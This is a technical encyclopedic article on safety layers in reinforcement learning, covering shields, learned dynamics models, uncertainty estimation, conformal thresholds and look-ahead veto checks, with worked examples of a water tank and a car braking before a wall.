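# Safety layers in reinforcement learning that use a learned dynamics model to veto actions and generate synthetic unsafe transitions

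## What a safety layer is and why it needs a model of consequences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real road. A safety layer is a component between the agent and the environment that passes on the agent's proposed action, corrects it or substitutes another. It is also called a shield or safety filter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a runtime module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Refusing to execute a proposed action is called a veto.

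To veto actions usefully, a safety layer needs a way to predict their consequences. Engineers can supply this knowledge by hand, or they can use a learned dynamics model, which is a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model can also generate simulated accidents, which both the agent and the safety layer can learn from.

### Learning by trial and error

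At each time step, the agent observes the state, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The move from one state to the next is called a transition. Because the outcome may be partly random, each next state s′ has a probability P(s′ | s, a) of following action a in state s. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard formalism that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

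A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to learn by trying actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration rules, such as epsilon-greedy, which picks a random action some fraction of the time, do nothing to avoid danger. In an Atari game this loses some points, but a robot helicopter that explores the same way may fly into the ground. Engineers often hard-code an escape manoeuvre to prevent such accidents, which works while the possible failures are few and known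 in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the possible failures for an agent that runs a power grid.

A large negative reward for accidents does not solve this either, since the agent has to have an accident to receive the penalty, though it may improve the final policy. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides methods into two groups. Some aim for safety after convergence, and their intermediate policies may violate the constraints. Others aim for safety during training, so every intermediate policy must satisfy the constraints. This stricter aim requires either a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment or very cautious exploration. Safety after convergence may be enough for an agent that learns entirely in a simulator, but a robot that learns on its own hardware also needs safety during training.

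### States that are already lost

A safety layer needs to look more than one step ahead, because an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car that is heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. A safety layer that blocked only actions whose next state is an accident would have allowed every action up to this point, because none of them led directly to a collision. By the time it detects a collision one step ahead, every available action leads to it.

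Thomas and colleagues define the distinction precisely. The engineer specifies a set of unsafe states, which are those that count as violations, such as a collision or a fall. A state outside that set is irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads into the set. (Thomas and colleagues call both kinds "unsafe", but here the word refers only to the first, for clarity.) The engineer does not have to specify which states are irrecoverable, and usually could not, because that depends on the dynamics, such as how hard the car brakes or how quickly the robot can shift its weight.

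A safety layer needs a model of consequences because it has to block the action that leads into an irrecoverable state, and such a state may look harmless. The number of steps the layer looks ahead is its horizon. For the car, the horizon doesn't need to be longer than the time it takes to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume more generally that any irrecoverable state must end in a violation within some fixed number of steps. This assumption is reasonable for falls and collisions, but less so for harms that build up slowly.

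### Shields computed from a known model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classical shield, which needs two inputs before training begins. The first is a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The second is an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states, which has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

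An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment plays against the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation, which works backwards from the unsafe states. The algorithm marks these first, then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to add. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it.

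A water tank example shows how a model of consequences helps. The tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds after each switch. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rule and the worst case, in which three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with no outflow, add 6 litres. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore raise the level to 100, which the rule forbids, while opening it at 93 could raise it only to 99. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

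Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shielding on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run.

The guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. If the real tank could take in 3 litres a second, the limit of 93 would be wrong and the shield could not detect the error. Assuming the worst case can also forbid too many actions. A probabilistic version instead permits an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a threshold.

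Either way, somebody has to write the model, which Alshiekh and colleagues name as the main downside of their method. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory, partly because few practitioners know the modelling languages it requires. Their software removes much of the engineering work but generates models automatically only for a family of small grid worlds. The size of the environment is another obstacle. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

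### Asking a simulator instead

When an agent's environment is a computer program, the program can serve as the model. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, did this for Atari games, whose rules are hidden in the emulator's machine code and hard to write down. They defined 43 safety properties, from not losing a life to not overheating a gun, and tested well-known trained agents on them. All the agents violated 24 of the 43, and only four properties held for every agent.

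The bounded prescience shield runs the emulator forward from the current state before each move. An action is acceptable if at least one continuation of it stays safe for H steps. The shield picks the acceptable action that the agent ranks highest. If no action is acceptable, it lets the agent's own choice through. With H = 5, the shield made two of the agents satisfy all the properties whose violations result from the last few frames of play, without retraining them.

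With n actions and a horizon of H steps, the shield may have to examine n^H continuations, which is nearly 1.9 million for the Atari console's 18 actions and five steps. It rarely has to search that many, because it tries the agent's own plan first and explores alternatives only when that plan fails. But the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and some accidents have distant causes. In the game Bowling, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before the ball misses the pins. A classical shield can account for such delays because its backward computation has no fixed horizon.

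The method also needs an exact simulator that it can run many times before the agent acts. Such a simulator exists for Atari games but not for a street with pedestrians.

### The loop with a learned model

Where there is neither a handwritten model nor a simulator, the remaining option is to learn the model from the agent's own experience. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, built a complete system of this kind, which they call latent shielding. It uses a world model, a learned dynamics model that works on a compressed description of images or other rich observations. Training goes round in a loop:

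1. The agent acts in the real environment, at first at random. The system records each transition, with a label for whether a violation occurred.
2. Training fits the world model to these records, so that it predicts the next compressed state, the reward and the violation label.
3. Starting from recorded states, the model runs forward on its own predictions for 15 steps while the agent's current policy chooses the actions. Such a run is a rollout. Some rollouts pass through predicted violations, and these supply synthetic unsafe transitions.
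4. The agent updates its policy on the rollouts, including the penalties that the model has learned to expect around violations.
5. The agent returns to the real environment, now with the safety layer switched on. For each proposed action the safety layer generates a batch of short rollouts, and it vetoes the action if too large a share of them contain a violation. The new records join the old ones and the loop starts again.

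He and colleagues compared this with the same kind of agent without a shield, and with a bounded prescience shield that had access to the true simulator. In two tasks the agent moved through a grid with forbidden squares, and in two others it drove towards a cliff edge in a car whose controls sometimes stuck. The table gives total violations during training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | No shield | Learned shield | Shield with true simulator |
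|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid, generated layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |

The learned shield cut violations by between a third and a half in three of the tasks. On the generated grids it cut them by about 8%, well within the variation between runs. The gap between these results and those in the last column is partly due to having to learn the model. A shield with an untrained model blocks actions more or less arbitrarily, so He et al. left it off for the early episodes, during which the agent committed violations. They also state that the formal guarantee no longer holds, because the agent's safety depends on how accurate the model is.

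Other systems divide the work differently. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses one world model to look ahead, to train the agent, and to train a separate safe policy that takes over after a veto. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to the classical shield, but estimates the transition probabilities from data and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the safety layer alongside the agent, inside a model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Thomas and colleagues use no veto and instead shape the policy with penalties for imagined violations.

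Most of the ideas behind these systems are older than the systems themselves. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They also proposed using a model to predict whether an action would take the agent outside the region known to be safe, and limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. They listed these as separate research directions and had hand-built simulators in mind.

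### Safety critics, which do without a model

There is a simpler way to learn which actions are dangerous. A safety critic is a learned estimate of the future safety cost of following a given policy, and it needs no prediction of the states in between. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what happens next, and γ here discounts distant failures. The value Q(s, a) is then roughly the probability that the agent will fail at some point after taking action a. The agent samples only actions for which it is below a threshold. This is cheap at run time, since screening an action takes one evaluation of a network and no rollouts.

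The critic needs records of failures to learn which actions are unsafe. If the records contain none, I(s) is 0 throughout, and Q = 0 everywhere satisfies the equation. A critic trained on such records would approve every action. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that learning to be safe requires visits to unsafe states, and they use a pre-training environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. Without such an environment, the critic has to learn from real accidents.

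A dynamics model can do better when the engineer can define an accident in advance. A model trained on ordinary driving can learn how a car brakes. Combined with a rule for which positions count as a collision, that may be enough to predict a crash that has never happened. Thomas and colleagues give this as their main reason for using a model. The advantage shrinks when the system has to learn from images what an accident looks like, as latent shielding does. Latent shielding gets its violation labels from experience, and He and colleagues concede that, without pre-training, their agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they are.

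## Learning a dynamics model that predicts danger and knows its limits

A learned model is least reliable where the agent has the least experience, and a careful agent has little experience of danger. A safety layer therefore needs a model that predicts the next state, identifies whether that state counts as a violation, and indicates whether it had enough data to make the prediction trustworthy.

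### Fitting the model to recorded transitions

The model learns from recorded transitions (s, a, s′), where a must be the action that was executed. When the safety layer replaces an action, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its model on the replacement, because the replacement produced the next state.

A common design is a neural network that takes s and a and outputs a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which together define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state. Σ is usually diagonal, with one variance for each state variable. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under its predictions, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use this loss for each transition:

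(μ − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − s′) + log det Σ.

The first term is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance, so an error adds less to the loss where the network predicts a high variance. The second term penalises high variance, which stops the network from predicting an enormous variance everywhere. For a single state variable with squared error e², the loss e²/v + log v is lowest when the variance v equals e². Over many similar transitions, the predicted variance settles near the average squared error. The network thus learns how random the environment is, even though the records contain no label for randomness.

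### Three families of model

**Ensembles of Gaussian networks.** A single network tends to overfit when data are scarce, as they are early in training. An ensemble consists of several networks of the kind just described, all trained on the same task. Its members differ because each is trained on a resampled version of the data or, as in Thomas and colleagues' system, starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. Ensembles can handle complex, high-dimensional dynamics, learn from large datasets and need little prior knowledge. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-wheeled racing robot whose policy was trained in such a model. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

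An ensemble requires training and running several networks. It can also make the predicted spread of outcomes much wider than the real one over a long rollout. A randomly chosen member usually predicts each step, so disagreement between members enters the rollout as if it were randomness in the environment.

**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new state and action with the recorded ones. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses one for each state variable, to predict how much that variable will change in the next step. For a new input x, the predicted mean and variance are

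m(x) = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,
v(x) = k\*\* − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

The recorded changes are in y, and σ² is the noise variance. K contains the similarities between recorded inputs, k\* contains those between x and each recorded input, and k\*\* is the similarity of x to itself. The subtracted term in v(x) is how much the data reduce the uncertainty. Far from all recorded inputs, k\* is close to zero, so the variance is close to k\*\*, its value before any data. The variance of a Gaussian process therefore shows where data are lacking, without an ensemble.

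This makes Gaussian processes attractive when data are scarce. Goodall can also use formulas to approximate the uncertainty several steps ahead, without sampling rollouts. But the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. Goodall reduces this by summarising the data with a smaller set of representative points. The settings of the process, such as how quickly similarity falls off with distance, also have to be fitted. Goodall's agents committed some violations early in training, before the models were well calibrated.

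**Recurrent world models.** Neither of these families suits raw camera images. In one simulated task that Seo and colleagues studied, a robot arm receives two 128 × 128 colour images at each step, a total of 98,304 numbers. Their world model compresses these and the arm's position readings into 1,536 numbers.

He and colleagues use the same type of world model, a recurrent state-space model. Its compressed state has two parts. The first is a memory, h, which the model updates at each step from the previous compressed state and action. It can carry information that a single image lacks, such as how fast something is moving. The second, z, is random. When real images are available, one network computes z from the memory and the current image. Another network learns to predict z from the memory alone, which lets the model run forward without images.

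Such models are large, and they must learn the compression and the dynamics at the same time. Their errors can also look plausible. Seo and colleagues give a toy example where the training images never show a car entering one of the forbidden regions. When a rollout takes the car into that region, the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. A safety layer that relied on this rollout would let the car enter the region.

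### Adding danger to the model

The simplest method is to apply the engineer's definition of a violation to the predicted states, as Thomas and colleagues do when they check whether a simulated robot has fallen over. Goodall checks whether state variables exceed their limits and whether the system enters a forbidden region. Such tests work only if the predicted state contains the quantities they refer to. A robot's joint angles and height are usually enough, but the 1,536 numbers of a compressed image are not, because none of them represents a definite quantity such as the distance to a wall.

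For compressed states the alternative is a learned violation classifier. He and colleagues attach one to their world model and train everything together with the loss

L_model = L_observation + L_reward + L_KL + L_violation.

The first two terms measure errors in reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Here it compares the z predicted from memory with the z computed from the actual image. He and colleagues added the last term, a weighted cross-entropy. In its standard form it is

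L_violation = −[w·y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q)],

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, q is the predicted probability of a violation, and w is the weight on violations.

The weight compensates for the rarity of violations. If one transition in a hundred is a violation, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 99% of the time but useless to a safety layer. He and colleagues set w to 3, so each violation counts as much as three safe transitions. For states in which violations occur with probability p, the loss is lowest at q = wp/(wp + 1 − p). With w = 3, q exceeds one half once p exceeds one quarter, so the classifier flags some states that an unweighted one would label safe. This reduces missed violations but causes more false vetoes. It also makes q higher than the true probability of a violation, which matters if the safety layer compares q with a risk threshold.

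Weighting cannot supply kinds of accident that are missing from the data. Seo et al. included 90 failures among the 720 recorded runs for an experiment in which a robot arm pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. Including real failures is practical when an accident only means rebuilding a toy tower. He et al. noticed a related problem in their grid tasks, where the agent protected by the true simulator never entered a forbidden square. Its world model seemed worse at predicting what lay ahead than that of their own agent, and they suggest that it had trouble representing unsafe states the agent had never visited. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from inspecting predicted images.

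A third option is for the model to predict a cost, a number for how harmful a step is, much as it predicts reward. A violation label is the special case in which the cost is 0 or 1. Costs suit harms that come in degrees, such as wear on a motor. They are also required by constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. But a model trained to predict the average cost can give the same number for a small harm that is certain and a disaster that is unlikely, and a safety layer may need to treat these differently.

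### Randomness and ignorance

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random, as when a gust of wind hits a drone (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the model has been trained on too few similar transitions (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. A safety layer should treat the two differently. It can allow for familiar randomness by leaving a margin, but where the model has too little data, the predicted margin may itself be wrong.

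The kind of uncertainty in a prediction cannot be determined from its variance alone. Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, predict a car's speed in metres per second after it brakes.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average of the variances | Variance of the means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Ensemble B | 7.6 ± 0.7 | 12.4 ± 0.7 | 0.49 | 5.76 | 6.25 |

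The figures after ± are standard deviations. The members of ensemble A both predict a similar, wide spread of outcomes, as they might after training on many recorded stops on loose gravel. The members of ensemble B predict narrow but conflicting ranges, as they might on a surface missing from their training data. The total variance is the same in both cases, so a safety layer that set a limit on it would have to block both actions or allow both. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) includes total variance among its uncertainty measures and describes it as a combination of the two kinds of uncertainty.

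The variance of the means does separate A from B, but it ignores how wide the individual predictions are. Two members whose means differ by 4.8 strongly disagree if each predicts a standard deviation of 0.7, but their predictions are nearly identical if each standard deviation is 10.

### Measuring disagreement

The Jensen-Rényi divergence, which Seo and colleagues use, takes the widths into account. It is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If all the members predict the same distribution, combining them adds no spread and the divergence is zero. For most kinds of entropy this calculation needs slow sampling when the members are Gaussian. The quadratic Rényi entropy gives an exact formula for K members:

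u = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ D(i, j)] + (1/K) Σᵢ log D(i, i).

The term D(i, j) measures how much the predictions of members i and j overlap. For a single variable with means μᵢ and μⱼ and variances vᵢ and vⱼ,

D(i, j) = (vᵢ + vⱼ)^(−1/2) · exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2(vᵢ + vⱼ))).

This gives u = 0 for ensemble A and 0.69 for ensemble B, which is log 2, the largest value two members can produce. If B's members had the same means but standard deviations of 10, u would be only about 0.03. Because u cannot exceed log K, moving the members' predictions further apart leaves it unchanged once they no longer overlap. This is harmless if the safety layer only checks whether u exceeds a threshold.

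Applying the measure to a world model takes some extra work. Seo and colleagues found that the spread the world model itself predicts is a poor guide to the randomness of the environment. Training several complete world models takes a lot of compute and can be unstable because the compressed state keeps changing as the models learn. Seo and colleagues instead train and freeze one world model, then train five to ten small networks to predict its next compressed state. This takes little compute, but the small networks' disagreement may not match the world model's errors. The method also measures disagreement about the transition from a state and action, not only whether the predicted state looks familiar. In the jumping car example, the predicted state looked familiar and only the jump was wrong.

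A different calculation defines the "sufficiently certain" set, the states and actions for which a system is willing to use its model. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a next state sampled from the ensemble. This sample mixes real randomness with model error. They then ask how precisely it determines what the environment itself would have done under the same random influences. For one variable, let v be the members' pooled variance and d the variance of their means. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the sample then has variance vd/(v + d). This is 0 for ensemble A. For ensemble B it is 0.45 out of a pooled variance of 0.49, so the sample gives almost no information about the real outcome. The entropy H of what remains is the information lost by using the model in place of the environment, and the set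 is

E = {(s, a) : H(s, a) ≤ λ}.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its safety layer to keep the agent inside this set. As new data arrive, the set can grow and the layer can permit more actions.

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction. This can happen because of what *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls model inadequacy, the error that remains in the best version of a model even with unlimited data. If every member is too simple to represent how a tyre loses its grip, all of them may converge on the same wrong prediction, and neither measure will detect the error. The entropy method assumes that inside E the predictions have no systematic error and do not understate the randomness. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) makes the same two assumptions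 in its safety calculations. It argues that a suitable starting variance can enforce the assumption about randomness, and that the one about systematic error typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. This is plausible for smooth motion that the data cover well, but low disagreement cannot confirm it.

### Setting the threshold

Both measures need a threshold, and a badly chosen one can undo the benefit of a good measure. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) sets its threshold by taking a quantile of the model's uncertainty one step away from recorded states and averaging it over the rounds of training so far. The threshold then follows the model's typical uncertainty, but it has no stated error rate.

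Seo and colleagues get an error rate from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds using held-out data. They set aside N recorded trajectories that play no part in training, and then proceed as follows:

1. Compute the divergence u for every transition in the held-out trajectories.
2. Give each trajectory a score, which is the value that at most a share α₁ of its transitions exceed.
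3. Sort the N scores and use the one at position (1 − α₂)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.

For the Jenga task, N was 30 and both shares were 10%, so the threshold was the 28th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 28 in 31 chance, or about 90%, of falling at or below the threshold. The method ranks whole trajectories because successive transitions depend on one another, so the ranking argument would fail for individual transitions.

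The Jenga robot thus has a guarantee that, with at least 90% probability, at least 90% of the transitions in a new trajectory of the familiar kind will count as familiar. This limits one cause of false vetoes. But the 90% probability is an average over possible held-out sets, and the true probability for a particular set can be lower. With 30 trajectories, the formula from Seo and colleagues gives about a 4% chance that it is below 80%. With the 500 trajectories they used for a simulated car, it would rarely differ from its 95% target by more than two percentage points.

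The method does not guarantee that unfamiliar transitions will exceed the threshold, because the held-out data contain none. A measure that gave every transition the same value would satisfy the guarantee but catch no unfamiliar transitions. Catching them depends on whether the ensemble disagrees about them, which only experiments can show. The guarantee also does not cover the accuracy of predictions that count as familiar, and it no longer holds when the source of the trajectories changes, as it does whenever the agent learns a new policy. Seo and colleagues avoid that difficulty by working with a fixed dataset.

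They tested detection on the simulated car, using 1,000 training trajectories that never entered the forbidden region. They compared the resulting safety judgements with exact ones computed from the car's true dynamics.

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence, calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% |
| The same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
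| The same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Variance of the ensemble's means | 88% | 97% |
| Largest variance predicted by any member | 78% | 88% |
| Rarity of the state and action in the data | 98% | 87% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 56% |

The threshold mattered far more here than the choice between the divergence and the variance of the means. Raising it by 0.3 made the system miss more than half of the unsafe states. The divergence showed a clearer advantage in a harder simulated task, where a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The failure rate was 20% with the divergence and 18% with the variance of the means, compared with 41% with no safety layer. But the arm ran out of time in only 8% of attempts with the divergence, compared with 28% with the variance, largely because the variance triggered more interventions.

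The car test favoured the method in one respect, because the forbidden region was also the only important region missing from the data. In a second test with the car, the area beyond the edge of the map was unfamiliar but safe, and the car could legitimately drive there to avoid the obstacle. Seo and colleagues had to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity in that area to keep the safety layer from becoming too cautious. This required the car's true position, which a robot that sees only through its cameras would not have.

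## Deciding on a veto by simulating what follows an action

Safety layers usually use the trained model to simulate the proposed action several times, and veto it if too many of the simulated futures contain a violation. Latent shielding also follows this rule.

### The look-ahead check

Besides the current state s and the proposed action a, the check needs a horizon H, a number of rollouts N, a threshold τ, and a continuation rule that chooses the later actions in each rollout. It works as follows:

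1. Start the model in s, play a, and sample a next state.
2. Let the continuation rule choose the next action and sample again, until the rollout covers H steps.
3. Mark the rollout as unsafe if any of its states counts as a violation, according to either the engineer's definition or a learned classifier.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are N rollouts, and calculate the share p̂ that are unsafe.
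5. Veto a if p̂ > τ. Otherwise execute it.

The safety layer repeats the check at the next time step, starting from the state the environment has actually reached. The share p̂ estimates the probability of a violation within H steps, provided that the model is accurate and the agent then follows the continuation rule. If the model and the rule are both deterministic, all the rollouts are identical and one is enough.

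### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is 8 units from a wall and moving at speed 3. At each step it can brake, coast or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, though its speed can't fall below 0. It then moves forward by its new speed. The car crashes if its distance to the wall is 0 or less. The model is exactly correct, so any mistake comes from the check itself.

| Proposed action | Distances if the car brakes fully afterwards | Distances if the car repeats the action |
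|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4, 1, −1 (crash) | 4, −1 (crash) |
| Coast | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 2, −1 (crash) |
| Brake | 6, 5, 5 | 6, 5, 5 |

Accelerating makes a crash unavoidable. It leaves the car 4 units from the wall at speed 4, and even with full braking, the car crashes on the third step. A check that assumed full braking but looked only one or two steps ahead would miss the crash and allow the action.

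The faster the car is moving, the further ahead the check must look. From speed v, a braking car covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units before it stops, so it can avoid the wall if and only if the wall is more than v(v − 1)/2 units away. After accelerating to speed 4, the car is 4 units from the wall but needs 6 units to stop.

If the car's speed after the proposed action is v, braking takes at most v − 1 further moves, so a horizon of v steps, including the action itself, is always enough. Three steps are enough in this example, but if the car started 10 units away, its distances after accelerating would be 6, 3, 1 and 0, and a check of fewer than four steps would miss the crash.

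### Will the policy crash, or can a crash still be avoided?

Whether a check vetoes coasting depends on the continuation rule as well as the horizon. The car can coast once and still stop 2 units from the wall, so a check that only requires the car to be able to stop allows it. But if the agent's current policy is to keep coasting, a rollout of that policy ends in a crash at the third step, so a check that simulates the policy that far vetoes the action.

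A policy check tests whether the agent will crash if it continues with its current policy. With a horizon of three steps, it vetoes coasting immediately. A recoverability check tests whether any continuation avoids the crash, so it lets the car coast once, which leaves it 5 units away at speed 3. Coasting again would leave the car 2 units away when it needs 3 to stop, so the recoverability check vetoes coasting at this step, the last one at which intervening can prevent the crash.

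With the same model and horizon, a policy check vetoes everything that a recoverability check vetoes, because if every continuation crashes, the policy's continuation does too. It also vetoes some actions that could still be corrected later. These extra vetoes leave a margin for model error, but they depend on how good the policy is. A half-trained policy crashes in many rollouts, so the safety layer blocks actions that it will allow once the policy has learned to brake.

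The rollouts of a policy check also leave out the safety layer, which could intervene again at the next step in the real environment. They therefore overestimate the risk whenever a later veto could still prevent the accident. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the shield in the simulation. When an action leads to danger within a set number of steps, the method uses the model to simulate a game between the reward-seeking agent and the shield, then executes the action that does best in that game.

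A recoverability check is harder to compute than a policy check, whose rollout needs only one model step for each step of the horizon. In the car example, full braking is the best escape, but in general the safety layer has to search for one. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does for the bounded prescience shield, and with continuous actions no finite search can cover them all.

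A compromise is to let the backup policy choose the later actions. If it avoids a violation in the model, the action is recoverable as far as the model can predict. If it does not, a different sequence of later actions might still avoid one.

### Latent shielding

Latent shielding, the 2021 system discussed earlier, uses a policy check. He et al. argue that following the policy in the rollouts saves computation, because the safety layer spends no time on actions the agent is unlikely to take. They add a little noise to the policy's actions so that the rollouts also cover some less likely ones. They use 20 rollouts of 2 steps for the grid tasks and 10 rollouts of 6 steps for the car near a cliff.

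Two simulated steps are enough in the grid tasks because the agent can always stay where it is. It can never be forced from a permitted square into a forbidden one, so the check only has to detect a forbidden square just before the agent enters it. The grid results therefore provide little evidence about whether the model can predict distant consequences.

In tests after training, latent shielding reduced violations per 500-step episode from 2.25 to 0.30 on the fixed grid and from 33.7 to 4.5 on procedurally generated grids. During training on the generated grids, however, violations fell by only about 8%.

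Part of the reason is that the tests used a finished model, while the training total includes the period when the model was poor and the layer was off or only partly on. The vetoes may also explain only part of the test results. During training, He and colleagues replaced the reward with a punishment whenever a violation occurred or the safety layer intervened. This taught the policy itself to avoid forbidden squares, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the vetoes.

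The cliff task suggests one advantage of sampling. When the controls stuck half of the time, agents went over the edge 0.54 times per test episode without a shield, 0.18 times with latent shielding, and 0.22 times with a shield that used the true simulator. The difference between the two shields means little because the results varied so much between episodes. But the simulator shield examined 1,024 trajectories at each step, while the latent shield sampled at most 20. He and colleagues suggest that their model captures the randomness of the controls better, which is plausible because trying each sequence of actions once reveals only one of its possible outcomes.

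### Safety critics as an extension of the horizon

Longer rollouts would detect more distant accidents, but each step starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* illustrates the limits of short rollouts using a robot on a grid where a conveyor belt leads to a vat of acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead steps onto the belt because the acid is further away. A safety critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous, so the model does not have to simulate the whole ride.

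Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) develop this idea into a general method, AMBS, in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They build it on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains its policy inside a recurrent world model. AMBS simulates H = 15 steps and uses safety critics to extend the check to T = 30 steps, about two seconds of play in an Atari game.

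The world model predicts a cost for each step, with a target of C = 10 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For each rollout, AMBS adds up the discounted costs of the simulated steps and a critic's estimate of the cost beyond them:

cost = ĉ₁ + γĉ₂ + … + γ^(H−2)ĉ_(H−1) + min(V₁, V₂).

V₁ and V₂ are the estimates, at the last simulated state, of two critics trained on rollouts in the world model. Taking the lower estimate counteracts the critics' tendency to produce overestimates that would cause false vetoes. The critics count only the first violation, so no state should have a value above C.

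A rollout counts as safe if its cost is below γ^(T−1)·C. A violation at step t adds γ^(t−1)·C, so a single violation within the first 30 steps raises the cost to at least this limit. With γ = 0.997, the limit is about 9.17.

Predicting a cost instead of a yes-or-no label helps when the timing of a collision is uncertain. If the model predicts a collision at either step 6 or step 7, it can assign a cost of about 5 to each step, and the total still exceeds the limit.

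The formula is less suitable for random events beyond step 15, because a critic's estimate is an average over possible futures. If half of those futures contain a violation, the estimate is at most 5, and a rollout with no earlier costs counts as safe. The critics can therefore detect an accident that is almost certain, such as the one at the end of the conveyor belt, but can miss a substantial risk.

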